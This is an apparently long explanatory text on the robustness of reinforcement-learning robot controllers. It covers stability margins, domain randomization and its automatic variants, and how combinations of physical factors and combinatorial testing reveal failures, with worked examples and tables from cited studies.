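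With the length at 1, the mass can rise to 1.6, or 0.7 range widths past the edge, before the pendulum falls. If mass and length rise together, it falls once both reach about 1.265, only 0.03 widths past their edges. A product of factors, like mass times length here, may partly explain why returns on Usaratniwart's grids stayed high with one factor far outside its range and dropped sharply with two. Pasdar and Yaghmaie's algorithm soon moves from this starting controller towards gains further from instability.

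### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

For some linear systems, the optimal controller has a decent stability margin. In continuous time, if it measures the whole state exactly, it stays stable as long as its control input acts with more than half the assumed strength. Engineers wanted to know whether a similar guarantee holds when the controller has only noisy, partial measurements and must estimate the rest of the state from a model.

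Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered this with a counterexample and the abstract "There are none." His system has two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Let s be the true strength of the push divided by the assumed strength. The optimal controller can be stable only if

s < 1 + 1/(d·f), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the penalty on errors relative to the penalty on effort, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances. A push 5.6% stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable when both are 1, and this margin falls to 0.09% when both are 1,000. Raising q and σ further can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though the controller is optimal for each pair of values.

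In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) found that reinforcement learning can run into the same problem. They repeated Doyle's example in time steps of 0.1 seconds, and the optimal controller was stable for strengths from 0.9802 to 1.0007 times the assumed value. They then started from many random controllers and improved each one in small steps. To save time, they calculated each controller's cost exactly from the system's equations, whereas a typical reinforcement learning algorithm would estimate it from many trials. The best controller they found had a cost 8.3% higher than the optimal one and was stable from 0.9633 to 1.0109, so a strength little more than 1% above the assumed value would still cause failure.

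Venkataraman and Seiler varied the strength of the push by up to 10, 20, 30 and 40% during training. More variation widened the margins but worsened performance. Training with stronger random disturbances instead made the margins smaller. Such disturbances act on the system from outside and don't change how it responds to each correction, as an error in the push's strength does.

The second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, shows that a good score is a poor guide to robustness. In 25 training runs that did not randomize the strength of the push, the costs all fell between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072, but the guaranteed margins for that strength ranged from 1.3% to 31%.

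These systems are small and linear, and Doyle chose his to make a point. A walking robot that measures its joints and body rotation well may have much larger margins. But neither a high return nor optimality is evidence of a large margin, so somebody has to measure it for each controller, as Doyle concluded.

### Motors, feet and falls

Real robots also have hard limits that linear models leave out, such as the maximum torque of their motors. Suppose that a 15 kg robot's leg motors can each deliver 24 newton-meters and that standing takes 0.8 newton-meters from each motor per kilogram of total weight. Without a load, each motor has 12 newton-meters left for recovering from stumbles. A 10 kg load reduces that to 4 newton-meters, and a 15 kg load reduces it to zero.

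At 10 kg this robot might walk well until it needs 5 newton-meters of torque to recover from a stumble. It either recovers from a stumble or falls, but stumbles vary in size, so the success rate over many episodes declines gradually as the load grows and smaller stumbles make the robot fall. Near 15 kg the robot can hardly stand, and the success rate drops to zero.

The decline can be more abrupt when friction is reduced. A foot grips as long as the ratio of sideways to vertical force on it stays below the friction coefficient. If a gait never needs a ratio above 0.3, lowering the coefficient from 1.2 to 0.31 doesn't affect the return. Just below 0.3, the foot starts to slide at the point in each step where the ratio is highest. Sliding friction is usually weaker than static friction, so a foot that has started to slide tends to keep sliding. The decline is less abrupt in a test with varied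 commands, because slow walking needs less grip than a sharp turn. That may be why Dai's narrow-range controller still completed about half of its simulated segments on the slippery floor.

Falls make all of these failures look more abrupt because a fall ends the episode, so the robot earns no further reward. The risk of falling also accumulates over time. The table shows how often a robot would stay up if it had the same small chance of falling at every step.

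| Chance of a fall per step | Still up after 2 s (100 steps) | Still up after 20 s (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

If a heavier load raised the chance of failure per step from 0.0001 to 0.001, the success rate would fall slightly in a two-second test and substantially in a 20-second test.

### When the right action reverses

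In the scalar example, the controller works only if b times its gain lies between 0.2 and 2.2. If b can be either 1 or −1, no single gain works for both values. A push that steadies the robot when b is 1 tips it over when b is −1, and the two correct pushes average to zero.

Benad and colleagues built their February 2026 benchmark around such conflicts. In actuator inversion, the basic case, the hidden switch multiplies every motor command by 1 or −1. Other tasks swap two command channels. Each controller trained on 20 settings and was tested on 20 new settings inside the training ranges and 20 outside them. There were ten episodes per setting and ten training runs. In the inversion tasks, both signs occurred in training, so only ordinary factors, such as mass or arm length, went outside their ranges.

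The earlier scores of 0.41 and 0.71 for plain randomization combined all of these settings. The next table separates the training settings (before the slash) from settings outside the training ranges (after it).

| Tasks | Best possible score | Plain randomization | True-factor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks with conflicting actions | 1 | 0.44 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| All tasks with ordinary factors only | 1 | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.56 |
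| Point mass, with inversion | 100 | 17 / 16 | 75 / 65 |
| Point mass, with friction instead | 100 | 72 / 61 | 71 / 54 |
| Steering task with a changing coefficient | 200 | 63 / 63 | 180 / 126 |

When the varied factors called for conflicting actions, controllers trained with plain randomization lost only 0.07 outside the training ranges, compared with 0.24 for ordinary factors. Their scores had little room to fall because they had already failed inside the ranges, where they scored 0.44 again on new settings. The cause is clearest in the point-mass task, where the controller had to push a mass to a goal. It scored 72 when friction varied but 17 when the direction of the push could reverse.

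The last row shows that the correct action can reverse without a switch. In that task, the controller must keep a number x near zero, and an action a changes x at the rate c₁a + c₂a². Both coefficients vary continuously from −5 to 5 in training. For small actions, the correct direction flips when c₁ crosses zero. A tester who looked only at the width of the range would miss this.

If training had included only one sign, the controller would fail immediately at the first reversal. In the scalar example with b = −1, each correction more than doubles the lean, and a lean of 1 degree passes 45 degrees within five steps, or a tenth of a second. On a real robot, a swapped motor polarity or a mirrored joint could have this effect.

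### How an average hides a sudden failure

As the earlier example of five controllers showed, averaging over training runs can make sudden failures look gradual. With many controllers whose limits are spread evenly between 10 and 20 kg, the average success rate falls in a straight line, from 80% at 12 kg to 50% at 15 kg and 20% at 18 kg. The slope depends only on how much the limits differ between runs, so it would be the same even if each controller went from success to failure within 10 grams.

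The spread between runs can show whether a gradual average decline comes from controllers that each fail suddenly at different limits. At 15 kg, half of these controllers score 100% and half score 0%, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If every controller had a 50% chance of success in each trial, 100 trials per controller would give a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Shifting each controller's curve so that its own limit lies at zero before averaging also helps, because sudden failures then appear as a steep step.

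Averaging over a second factor also makes the decline gradual, even with a single controller. At any fixed length l, the pendulum controller with a gain of 16 fails as soon as the mass exceeds 1.6/l. If a tester raises the mass while drawing the length at random from 0.75 to 1.25, the success rate is 100% up to a mass of 1.28, then falls to 63% at 1.5, 50% at 1.6, 10% at 2 and zero at about 2.13.

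An engineer who installs one controller on one robot sees one of these sudden limits rather than the average curve. At a load where the success rate averages 50% across training runs, the robot may work every time or never, depending on which run produced its controller.

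## Does training on wider ranges solve the problem?

Widening the training ranges to include everything the robot might meet turns extrapolation into interpolation. This can work well. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for 3-inch and 5-inch racing quadcopters. Controllers trained for one model crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights with the other, even when training had varied every physical parameter by up to 30%. A single controller trained on ranges wide enough for both models crashed in 5.4% of flights with the smaller drone and 1.2% with the larger.

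Training on wider ranges can also make a controller worse, as when Dai's wide-range robot learned to walk on its knees. A controller trained on wider ranges has to handle conditions that may call for different actions, and some of the simulated conditions may be impossible for any controller to handle.

### One controller for many worlds

The earlier example of a leaning robot, where each step multiplies the lean by 1.2 − b·k, shows how widening the range can worsen performance. A specialist controller tuned to a known push strength b can use a gain k that removes the lean in one step, at a cost of 1. If b can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the best single gain has an average cost of 1.14. For a range of 0.25 to 2.25, the best average cost rises to 1.86. Even at b = 1, well inside both ranges, the best gain for the wider range has a cost about 9% higher than the best gain for the narrower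 one. If the top of the range is more than 11 times the bottom, no single gain shrinks the lean across the whole range, because b·k must stay between 0.2 and 2.2.

Memory resolves some of these conflicts. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

x′ = a·x + u

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1 and u is the controller's action. Without control, x grows by 10% per step, and in the second case it also changes sign each time. A memoryless linear controller, u = k·x, needs a negative k in the first case and a positive k in the second. But two uncontrolled steps multiply x by 1.21 in both cases, so a controller that remembers the previous value of x can use the same correction for both. Setting u to −0.21 times that value makes x shrink by about 15% per step in the long run.

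Another of their examples is x′ = x + b·u, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1. No linear controller works for both values, with or without memory. A nonlinear one might, for instance by applying a small input and measuring which way x moves.

Fujinami and colleagues also trained one linear controller on ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths from 0.5 to 5. It performed substantially better only once it could use the five most recent states. They proved that this kind of training finds the best controller if the sampled systems are similar enough. The proof requires the systems to be more similar when the controller uses more past states, but using more past states also helps a controller cope with different systems, and they leave that conflict open.

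Memory does not help when the task is impossible. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cart that must hold its position on a frictionless slope. If the cart's strongest push equals half its weight, no controller can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Drawing the slope uniformly from −90 to 90 degrees would then make two thirds of the training episodes impossible.

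### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's robotics team had already trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers, after months of adjusting the randomization by hand. In 2019 they introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the controller improves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe the algorithm, which works as follows:

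1. Each factor starts with a range of zero width at its calibrated value, so training begins in a single simulated world.
2. The algorithm picks a factor and one end of its range at random. It fixes the factor at that boundary, draws all the others from their current ranges and runs an episode.
3. It adds the score to a list for that boundary. When the list is long enough, it averages the scores and clears the list.
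4. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the boundary moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the boundary moves inwards. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The algorithm mixes these boundary episodes with ordinary ones, in which it draws every factor from its current range, and the controller learns from both.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of the ranges by their entropy. For d factors with ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ,

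entropy = (1/d) · Σ log(bᵢ − aᵢ)

in units called nats per dimension. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the widths, so doubling every range adds 0.69. The number depends on the units chosen for each factor, and it doesn't show which factors have wide ranges.

They tested the method on the block task. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 target orientations in a row, dropped the block or run out of time. They ran each controller for 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand. The table gives the mean number of targets reached, with the median in brackets for the real hand.

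| Training ranges | Training time | Entropy | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 (1) |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 (0.5) |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 (2) |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 (11.5) |
| Automatic, XL | longer | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 (12.5) |
| Automatic, XXL | longer | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 (42) |

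Success on the real hand rose with entropy, but the wider ranges may not be the only cause. The small, medium and large controllers are snapshots of one training run, so the later ones had also trained for longer. The XL and XXL controllers were trained with more time and more computing power.

The fairest comparison is between the large controller and the one with hand-set ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The large one reached about five times as many targets. However, the team had chosen the hand-set ranges for an earlier version of the robot and simulator and not adjusted them since. A controller from the earlier project had averaged 18.8 targets on the old setup but only 4.0 on the new one. Part of the advantage of automatic randomization may therefore be that nobody had to retune it.

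Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the gradual widening mattered by training new controllers from scratch on fixed small, medium, large and XL ranges. Training took longer on wider fixed ranges, and a controller trained on growing ranges reached a high simulated score sooner than any of the fixed-range controllers.

### What a boundary test leaves out

A boundary moves outwards only after the controller has performed well enough on average with one factor at the edge of its range and the others drawn from their whole ranges. The controller may still fail when several factors are extreme together.

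Suppose, for example, that the earlier pendulum controller, which fails once mass times length reaches 1.6, stays the same while the ranges for mass and length widen. Both ranges start at 0.75, and their upper boundaries move out together as long as the pendulum stays up in at least 80% of boundary episodes. Both boundaries then stop at about 1.32. When mass and length are both at that value, their product is 1.75 and the pendulum always falls. But it falls in only about 2% of ordinary draws, all of them in that corner of the training box.

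In real training the controller keeps learning and might learn to handle such a corner, but episodes there are rare and become much rarer as the number of factors grows. The algorithm never specifically tests the corner, so the ranges can keep widening while the failure remains.

As with controller B, the average can hide failures at the boundary. In the block task, a hand that reached 50 targets in half of its episodes and dropped the block immediately in the rest would average 25.

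### Maximizing spread with a limit on failure

DORAEMON, the method that Tiboni and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts all the ranges together. It solves

maximize the entropy of p, subject to P(success) ≥ α

where p is the distribution of the factors and α is the lowest acceptable success rate. The engineer must define success, for example as a return above some threshold or a box ending up within 3 cm of a target. Each factor has a bell-shaped distribution between fixed limits, which starts narrow and can flatten until it is uniform.

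After a batch of training episodes, the algorithm estimates how often the controller would succeed under a slightly different distribution by giving more weight to episodes whose factor values would be more common there. It then picks the distribution with the highest entropy that stays close to the current one and keeps the estimated success rate at α or above. If the success rate has dropped below α, the algorithm first searches for a nearby distribution where the controller succeeds more often, which can narrow the spread. Every episode helps adjust all the factors, whereas a boundary episode in OpenAI's method affects only one end of one range.

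Tiboni and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated tasks with 2 to 13 factors. For the walker, the limits ran from about 25 to 175% of the central values, and for HalfCheetah from about 5 to 195%. DORAEMON did better than OpenAI's method on every task. It also did better than training on the full ranges from the start, even on tasks where its own distribution eventually became just as wide. But its performance on the walker and a simulated swimmer fell late in training, probably because it had begun to draw very hard or impossible settings.

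They used an α of 0.5, so the controller could fail in half of its training episodes. Stricter values kept the distribution narrower, and those controllers succeeded less often across the full ranges. But you can't tell much from a 50% success rate about how a controller handles any particular combination of factors, since the failures can be anywhere in the distribution.

The definition of success also determines how much performance the method gives up. When Tiboni and colleagues set the required return for the hopper at 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800, its median return fell to that threshold as the training distribution widened.

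In their hardware test, a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown center of mass. Training varied 17 factors, including the box's mass, its friction with the table, and the damping and friction of the arm's joints. The comparison included LSDR, an older method that fits its distribution to a target range chosen in advance. The simulated tests drew from the full ranges, and each method had 30 trials on the real arm.

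| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Mean final distance, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

All ten controllers trained on the full ranges from the start learned nothing useful and did worse than controllers trained without randomization. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real arm, 18 successes to 14, could be luck. OpenAI's method got the box closer to the target on average than LSDR did but had fewer successes, because many of its pushes ended just outside the 3 cm limit. Tiboni and colleagues say its result was weak because it widened the ranges slowly. They had far less computing power than OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show what the method could achieve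 with much longer training.

### How much performance does breadth cost?

Ferede and colleagues measured this loss of performance in real drone flights. For each drone, they trained controllers with every physical parameter varied by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30% from its measured value. They flew each of these controllers and the general controller three times around a track with seven gates, for 12 seconds per flight. The table gives mean rewards, which depend mostly on how far the drone gets along the track. The simulated flights started from the same positions as the real ones.

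| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General controller | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The controllers trained without variation earned the highest rewards in simulation but soon failed in real flight. Those trained with 10% variation earned almost as much in simulation and could fly the real track. More variation mainly slowed the drones down. Raising it from 10 to 30% reduced mean speed in real flight by about 10% for the smaller drone and 19% for the larger. The general controller took the smaller drone through 31 gates per flight, compared with 38 or 39 for the controller trained with 10% variation. With the larger drone, both controllers passed 46 or 47.

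The general controller trained on a much wider range of drones than the 30% controllers did, yet it scored higher in simulation. The way training varied the motors may explain this. For the 30% controllers, each of the four motors varied independently by up to 30%. For the general controller, most of the motor effects shared a common value drawn from a wide range, and individual motors differed from it only slightly or not at all. Drones with badly mismatched motors may be harder to fly fast than drones that are simply stronger or weaker. If so, how much a wider range lowers performance depends on which differences the training includes, as well as on how large they are.

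These results seem to come from one controller per setting, so some of the smaller differences may reflect luck in training.

For linear systems, theory gives a formula for part of this cost. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, bound how much worse a randomized controller is than the best one for the true system. With a single unknown factor, the part of the bound that depends on the sampling range is

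2 · V · H

where V is the variance of the sampled values and H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller's design assumes a wrong value. A uniform range of width w has variance w²/12, so doubling the width quadruples this part.

The formula applies only to very narrow ranges. One of the paper's examples is x′ = a·x + u, where the true value of a is 1.05 and the cost function penalizes effort 1,000 times as heavily as error. For this system, the general condition behind the bound allows a range no wider than about 2 × 10⁻¹³, but a direct calculation shows that a single controller can stabilize every value of a from 0.3 to 1.8. The bound therefore can't be used to estimate how much training on a range several kilograms wide would hurt performance.

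Fujinami and colleagues recommend sampling from the set of parameter values that fit the measurements of the real system. This set shrinks as more data arrive. In tests on a small linear system, controllers designed this way stabilized the system with less data than controllers designed for the single best estimate. As the amount of data grew, their performance also approached the optimum faster than that of controllers designed for the worst case. Fujinami and colleagues assume in their analysis that the sampled set contains the true system, and they leave the case where it does not for future work.

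### What the theory assumes about the real robot

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and more general analysis, also assumes that some unknown setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly.

Suppose that some controller falls short of the best possible return by at most C in every simulated world. The controller with the highest average return then has an average shortfall of at most C. If a share ν of the sampled worlds lies within a distance ε of the real one, its average shortfall in those worlds is at most C/ν, since no shortfall can be negative. This leads to the bound

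shortfall on the real system ≤ C/ν + L·ε

where L is the most that the controller's return changes per unit of distance near the real system.

Wider ranges weaken this guarantee. Doubling one range halves the share of draws near the real system. Doubling ten ranges divides that share by 1,024 and multiplies the first term by the same factor. The actual loss may grow much less, but the bound soon becomes too large to rule out any outcome. In the earlier example, controller A never fell more than 10 points short of 100, while controller B scored zero in 5% of the box. If the real robot lies in that 5%, the first term is 10/0.05 = 200 points, so the theorem does not rule out B's complete failure.

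The theorem has other conditions that robots often violate. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible controller with memory, and that the system can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. A robot that can't get up after a fall violates the second condition. They show that without this condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

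The theorem gives no guarantee if the real system lies outside the simulated family. Wider ranges can extend that family to include a heavier load or a slicker floor, but not a change that no randomized factor describes, such as the flexible frame of one of Eschmann's quadrotors.

### Random forces as an alternative

An experiment by Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) raised doubts about whether randomizing so many factors was worth the effort. In *Crossing the Gap*, they compared standard randomization with a simpler method that keeps the simulator's physical factors fixed and applies small random forces at every time step. They used a robot arm for three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck to a target and tilting a plate to slide an object to a target. Standard randomization required them to set ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, while random forces required only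 7 to 13 settings.

The table gives success rates for memoryless controllers, with simulation results before the slash and real-arm results after it. Each simulated test used the same kind of variation as the controller's training.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Randomized factors | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
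| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |

Random forces gave the highest success rate on all three real tasks. Valassakis and colleagues concluded only that random forces worked at least as well as randomized factors, because no method was best on every measure. The real tests were also small, with 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and seven for sliding.

Much of the difference in pushing and sliding arose before the controllers reached the real arm. Those trained with randomized factors succeeded in only about half of the simulated trials, so they had not learned to handle their own training conditions. Some combinations of factors also made the simulator behave badly enough to disrupt learning. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days choosing the ranges and allowed themselves up to two rounds of adjustment after tests on the real arm. The random forces took a few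 hours to set and needed no such adjustment. The controllers trained with randomized factors might have done better with unlimited tuning.

In the sliding task, the controller with randomized factors was again cautious at the expense of performance. It never let the object fall off the plate, but it never got it to the target either. With random forces, the controller got the object to the target in one of seven trials and dropped it in four.

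These tests used an ordinary arm that the simulator already matched fairly well, so they don't show whether random forces help with a load or a floor far outside the normal range. They may not, because random forces average out to zero, while an extra load pulls down all the time. In Venkataraman and Seiler's linear example, stronger random disturbances in training even reduced the stability margins.

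## How many factors, and combinations of factors, can training cover?

Most of the worked examples so far have one or two factors, but real projects randomize many more, up to 95 in Peng's puck-pushing experiment. Each added factor multiplies the number of possible combinations, and a training run can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Training can still work because a controller rarely needs to have trained on the exact combination it faces. How many combinations training can safely leave out depends on how strongly the factors affect one another.

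### Twenty ranges at once

Suppose an engineer randomizes 20 factors and chooses each range so that it has a 95% chance of containing the real robot's value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 values lie inside their ranges is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There is a 38% chance that exactly one lies outside and a 26% chance that two or more do. So even though each range is very likely to contain its value, the robot is more likely than not to fall outside the training ranges on at least one factor.

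Errors often have a common cause. A battery heavier than its data sheet states changes the robot's mass, inertia and center of mass together. If we don't assume the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 values lie inside their ranges could be anything from zero to 95%.

To raise the chance that all 20 ranges contain their values to 95%, each range would need a 99.74% chance of containing its own value, assuming independent errors. If the errors also follow a bell curve, each range has to become about one and a half times as wide, which makes the volume of the 20-dimensional box more than 5,000 times as large.

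### Corners, pairs and larger groups

With 20 factors, the training box has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, where every factor is at one end of its range. The 8,192 simulated robots that Zeng and colleagues ran on one graphics processor could visit them all in 128 episodes each. Peng's 95 parameters would give about 4 × 10²⁸ corners, too many for any computer to visit.

Even with only 20 factors, random draws almost never land near a corner, where every factor is close to an extreme. About 88% of draws have at least one factor in the outermost 5% at either end of its range, so training includes many draws near an edge. Only about 1% have six or more factors that close to an extreme at once, and the chance that all 20 are is 1 in 10²⁰.

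We can count the combinations in between by dividing each range into ten equal bins. Each pair of factors then has 100 cells, one for each combination of bins, and 20 factors form 190 pairs, for a total of 19,000 cells. The US standards agency NIST gives the general formula as vᵗ × C(n, t), where v is the number of values per factor and C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n.

A random episode visits one cell for every pair of factors, so it covers 190 of the 19,000 cells. The chance that 2,000 episodes all miss a particular cell is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so they almost certainly visit every cell. The next table extends the calculation to larger groups of factors.

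| Factors taken together | Number of cells | Unvisited after 2,000 episodes | Unvisited after 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | almost certainly none | none |
| 3 | 1.14 million | 154,000 | none |
| 4 | 48 million | 40 million | none |
| 6 | 39 billion | 99.8% | 1.8 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | nearly all | nearly all |

A modern simulator can realistically run ten million episodes. That many episodes cover every four-factor cell and all but about 1 in 22,000 six-factor cells, but only one in ten trillion of the cells formed by all 20 factors.

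A controller may not learn to handle every cell it visits, though. In ten million episodes, each two-factor cell gets about 100,000 visits and each six-factor cell about ten. If the controller falls in one six-factor cell, its average success rate drops by only one millionth, so the failure has almost no effect on the training updates.

### Why training need not visit every cell

Two factors interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Let mass go from m to m′ and friction from f to f′, and let J be the controller's return. The interaction is

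[J(m′, f′) − J(m, f′)] − [J(m′, f) − J(m, f)]

or the effect of the extra mass on one floor minus its effect on the other. If extra mass costs 10 points on a dry floor and 10 on a wet one, the interaction is zero. If it costs 10 on the dry floor and 40 on the wet one, the interaction is −30.

If no factors interact, the return is a sum of 20 separate effects, and with ten bins per factor, 200 numbers describe it completely. If factors interact only in pairs, about 19,000 numbers are enough. Ten million episodes give ample data for either case, although they leave nearly all of the 10²⁰ full combinations unvisited.

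Coverage also gets easier when few of the factors matter. If only three of the 20 affect the robot noticeably, the relevant grid has 1,000 cells, and training visits each one about 10,000 times. Smooth effects help too, since a controller that works at 4.0 and 4.4 kg will probably work at 4.2 kg. None of this helps with a reversed motor or any other change that requires a different action.

An engineer can check how many factors matter with variance-based sensitivity analysis, whose standard measures carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The method draws the factors at random, measures how much the return varies and divides that variance among the factors and their interactions. For factor i, the first-order Sobol index is

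Sᵢ = Var( E[J | ξᵢ] ) / Var(J)

Here E[J | ξᵢ] is the return at one value of factor i, averaged over the other factors. The index is the share of the variance that factor i explains alone. The total index adds the share from every interaction that involves factor i. It equals the share of variance that would remain, on average, if all the other factors were known.

If a factor's total index is near zero, the engineer can fix that factor at one value without changing the results much, at least for that controller and those ranges. A small first-order index isn't enough to justify this, because the factor may affect the results only in combination with others.

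To estimate the indices, engineers usually start with two sets of random combinations. For each factor, they make a copy of the first set but take that factor's values from the second. With 20 factors and 1,000 combinations per set, this gives 22 sets, or 22,000 combinations. Evaluating them takes little compute compared with training.

### A failure that one-factor tests miss

Suppose a robot's mass and motor strength each range from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal, and its controller fails whenever mass divided by strength exceeds 1.5. A tester who changes one factor at a time finds no failures, because the ratio reaches only 1.25 at the highest mass and 1.33 at the lowest strength. The tester might even conclude that there is a safety margin, since with normal motors the robot wouldn't fail until its mass exceeded 1.5 times normal.

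When a heavy robot has weak motors, the ratio reaches 1.67. The failures form a triangle in that corner of the box, with strength below 0.83 and mass above 1.125. The triangle covers 2.1% of the box, so a test of 100 random combinations would miss it about one time in eight. The failures among light, powerful cars in the Gran Turismo test were similar, though most of them lay outside the training box.

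Sobol indices can give opposite impressions of this example, depending on what the tester measures.

| Measured quantity | Mass alone | Strength alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass divided by strength | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| Whether the controller fails | 9% | 15% | 76% |

The ratio changes smoothly, and over this range it is very nearly the sum of two separate effects. Failure depends on crossing a threshold, which usually takes both factors. An engineer who analyzed only a smooth quantity, such as energy use or walking speed, could conclude that interactions don't matter, even though falls depend almost entirely on them. A sensitivity analysis should therefore include the failure rate, although estimating it takes many more samples when failures are rare.

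Training would normally cover this corner, since about 42 of every 2,000 random episodes land in it. If the corner required each of six factors to be in the worst tenth of its range, only one episode in a million would land there.

### How many factors does a failure involve?

Software testers have the same problem. A program may fail only when, say, its pressure input is below 10 and its volume input is above 300. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two parameters caused most failures and that larger groups caused progressively fewer.

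*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a NASA application in which a single parameter value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two parameters accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. In a web server, a single value triggered roughly 40% of failures, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), who had never seen a failure that needed a combination of seven parameters. Testing every pair of values is therefore useful, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may miss 10 to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

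A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of t factors. The following four tests cover all pairs for three factors with two values each.

| Test | Mass | Friction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of low and high. The full set would take eight tests, and one of the four missing tests has all three factors high.

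The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. For 20 factors with two values each, eight tests cover every pair. In the first test, all factors are low. Each factor is high in four of the other seven tests, and no two factors are high in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, enough for 20 factors. Any two factors are high together at least once, because two groups of four tests can't fit into seven without overlapping. One of the eight tests would combine a heavy robot with weak motors and expose the failure in the earlier example, unless another factor in that test compensated.

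Arrays grow faster with the number of values per factor than with the number of factors. NIST says their size is proportional to vᵗ log n, so hundreds of factors are manageable but more than about ten values per factor are not. With ten bins per factor, covering every pair of bins takes at least 100 tests, while 1,000 random draws would still miss about one of the 19,000 cells. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal on hardware, where someone has to load the robot and pick it up after each fall.

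The software findings may not carry over to robots. In *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their claim of near-exhaustive testing to variables with a small set of discrete values. A robot's payload varies continuously, and if its range is divided into bins, a failure may occur in only part of one bin. The record of known failures may also be biased, because a bug that appears only when seven variables take unusual values at once is seldom seen.

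Robots also differ physically from software. A line of code can depend on two variables and ignore the rest, but all of a robot's physical factors act on the same motion. Suppose each of 20 factors adds a handicap between −1 and 1, and the robot falls when the total exceeds 10. No combination of six factors could make it fall if the other 14 stayed at their middle values. Yet about 300 out of ten million random episodes would end in a fall, each because many moderate handicaps added up. Random draws can find such failures, but a test plan that pushes a few factors to their limits and leaves the rest at normal can't.

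### A quadruped that needed more than one kind of variation

In *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellegarda and Nguyen (2021) show how randomizing one factor can change the benefit of randomizing another. They trained a simulated 12 kg quadruped to run as fast as it could. The full version of the training varied friction from 0.5 to 1 and the mass of each body part by up to 20%, and added a load of up to 15 kg in 80% of episodes. They then tested the controllers in a different simulator, in ten runs of up to 20 seconds each.

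| Varied in training | Mean distance | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | under 2 m | 0% |
| Friction | 5 m | 0% |
| Friction and load | 7 m | 0% |
| Friction and mass by 10% | 5 m | 0% |
| Friction and mass by 20% | 4 m | 0% |
| Friction, mass by 10% and load | 14 m | 0% |
| Friction, mass by 20% and load | 79 m | 100% |

Raising the variation in mass from 10% to 20% shortened the run by a meter when training included no loads. When training included loads, the same change lengthened the run by 65 meters. An engineer who tested each kind of variation separately would have discarded all of them.

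Varying mass and load presumably helped by stopping the controller from relying on details of the first simulator, not by preparing it for a heavier robot, since the test robot had normal masses and carried nothing. The results seem to come from one controller per row, so luck may explain some of the jump from 14 to 79 meters. Bellegarda and Nguyen never varied mass or load without also varying friction, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

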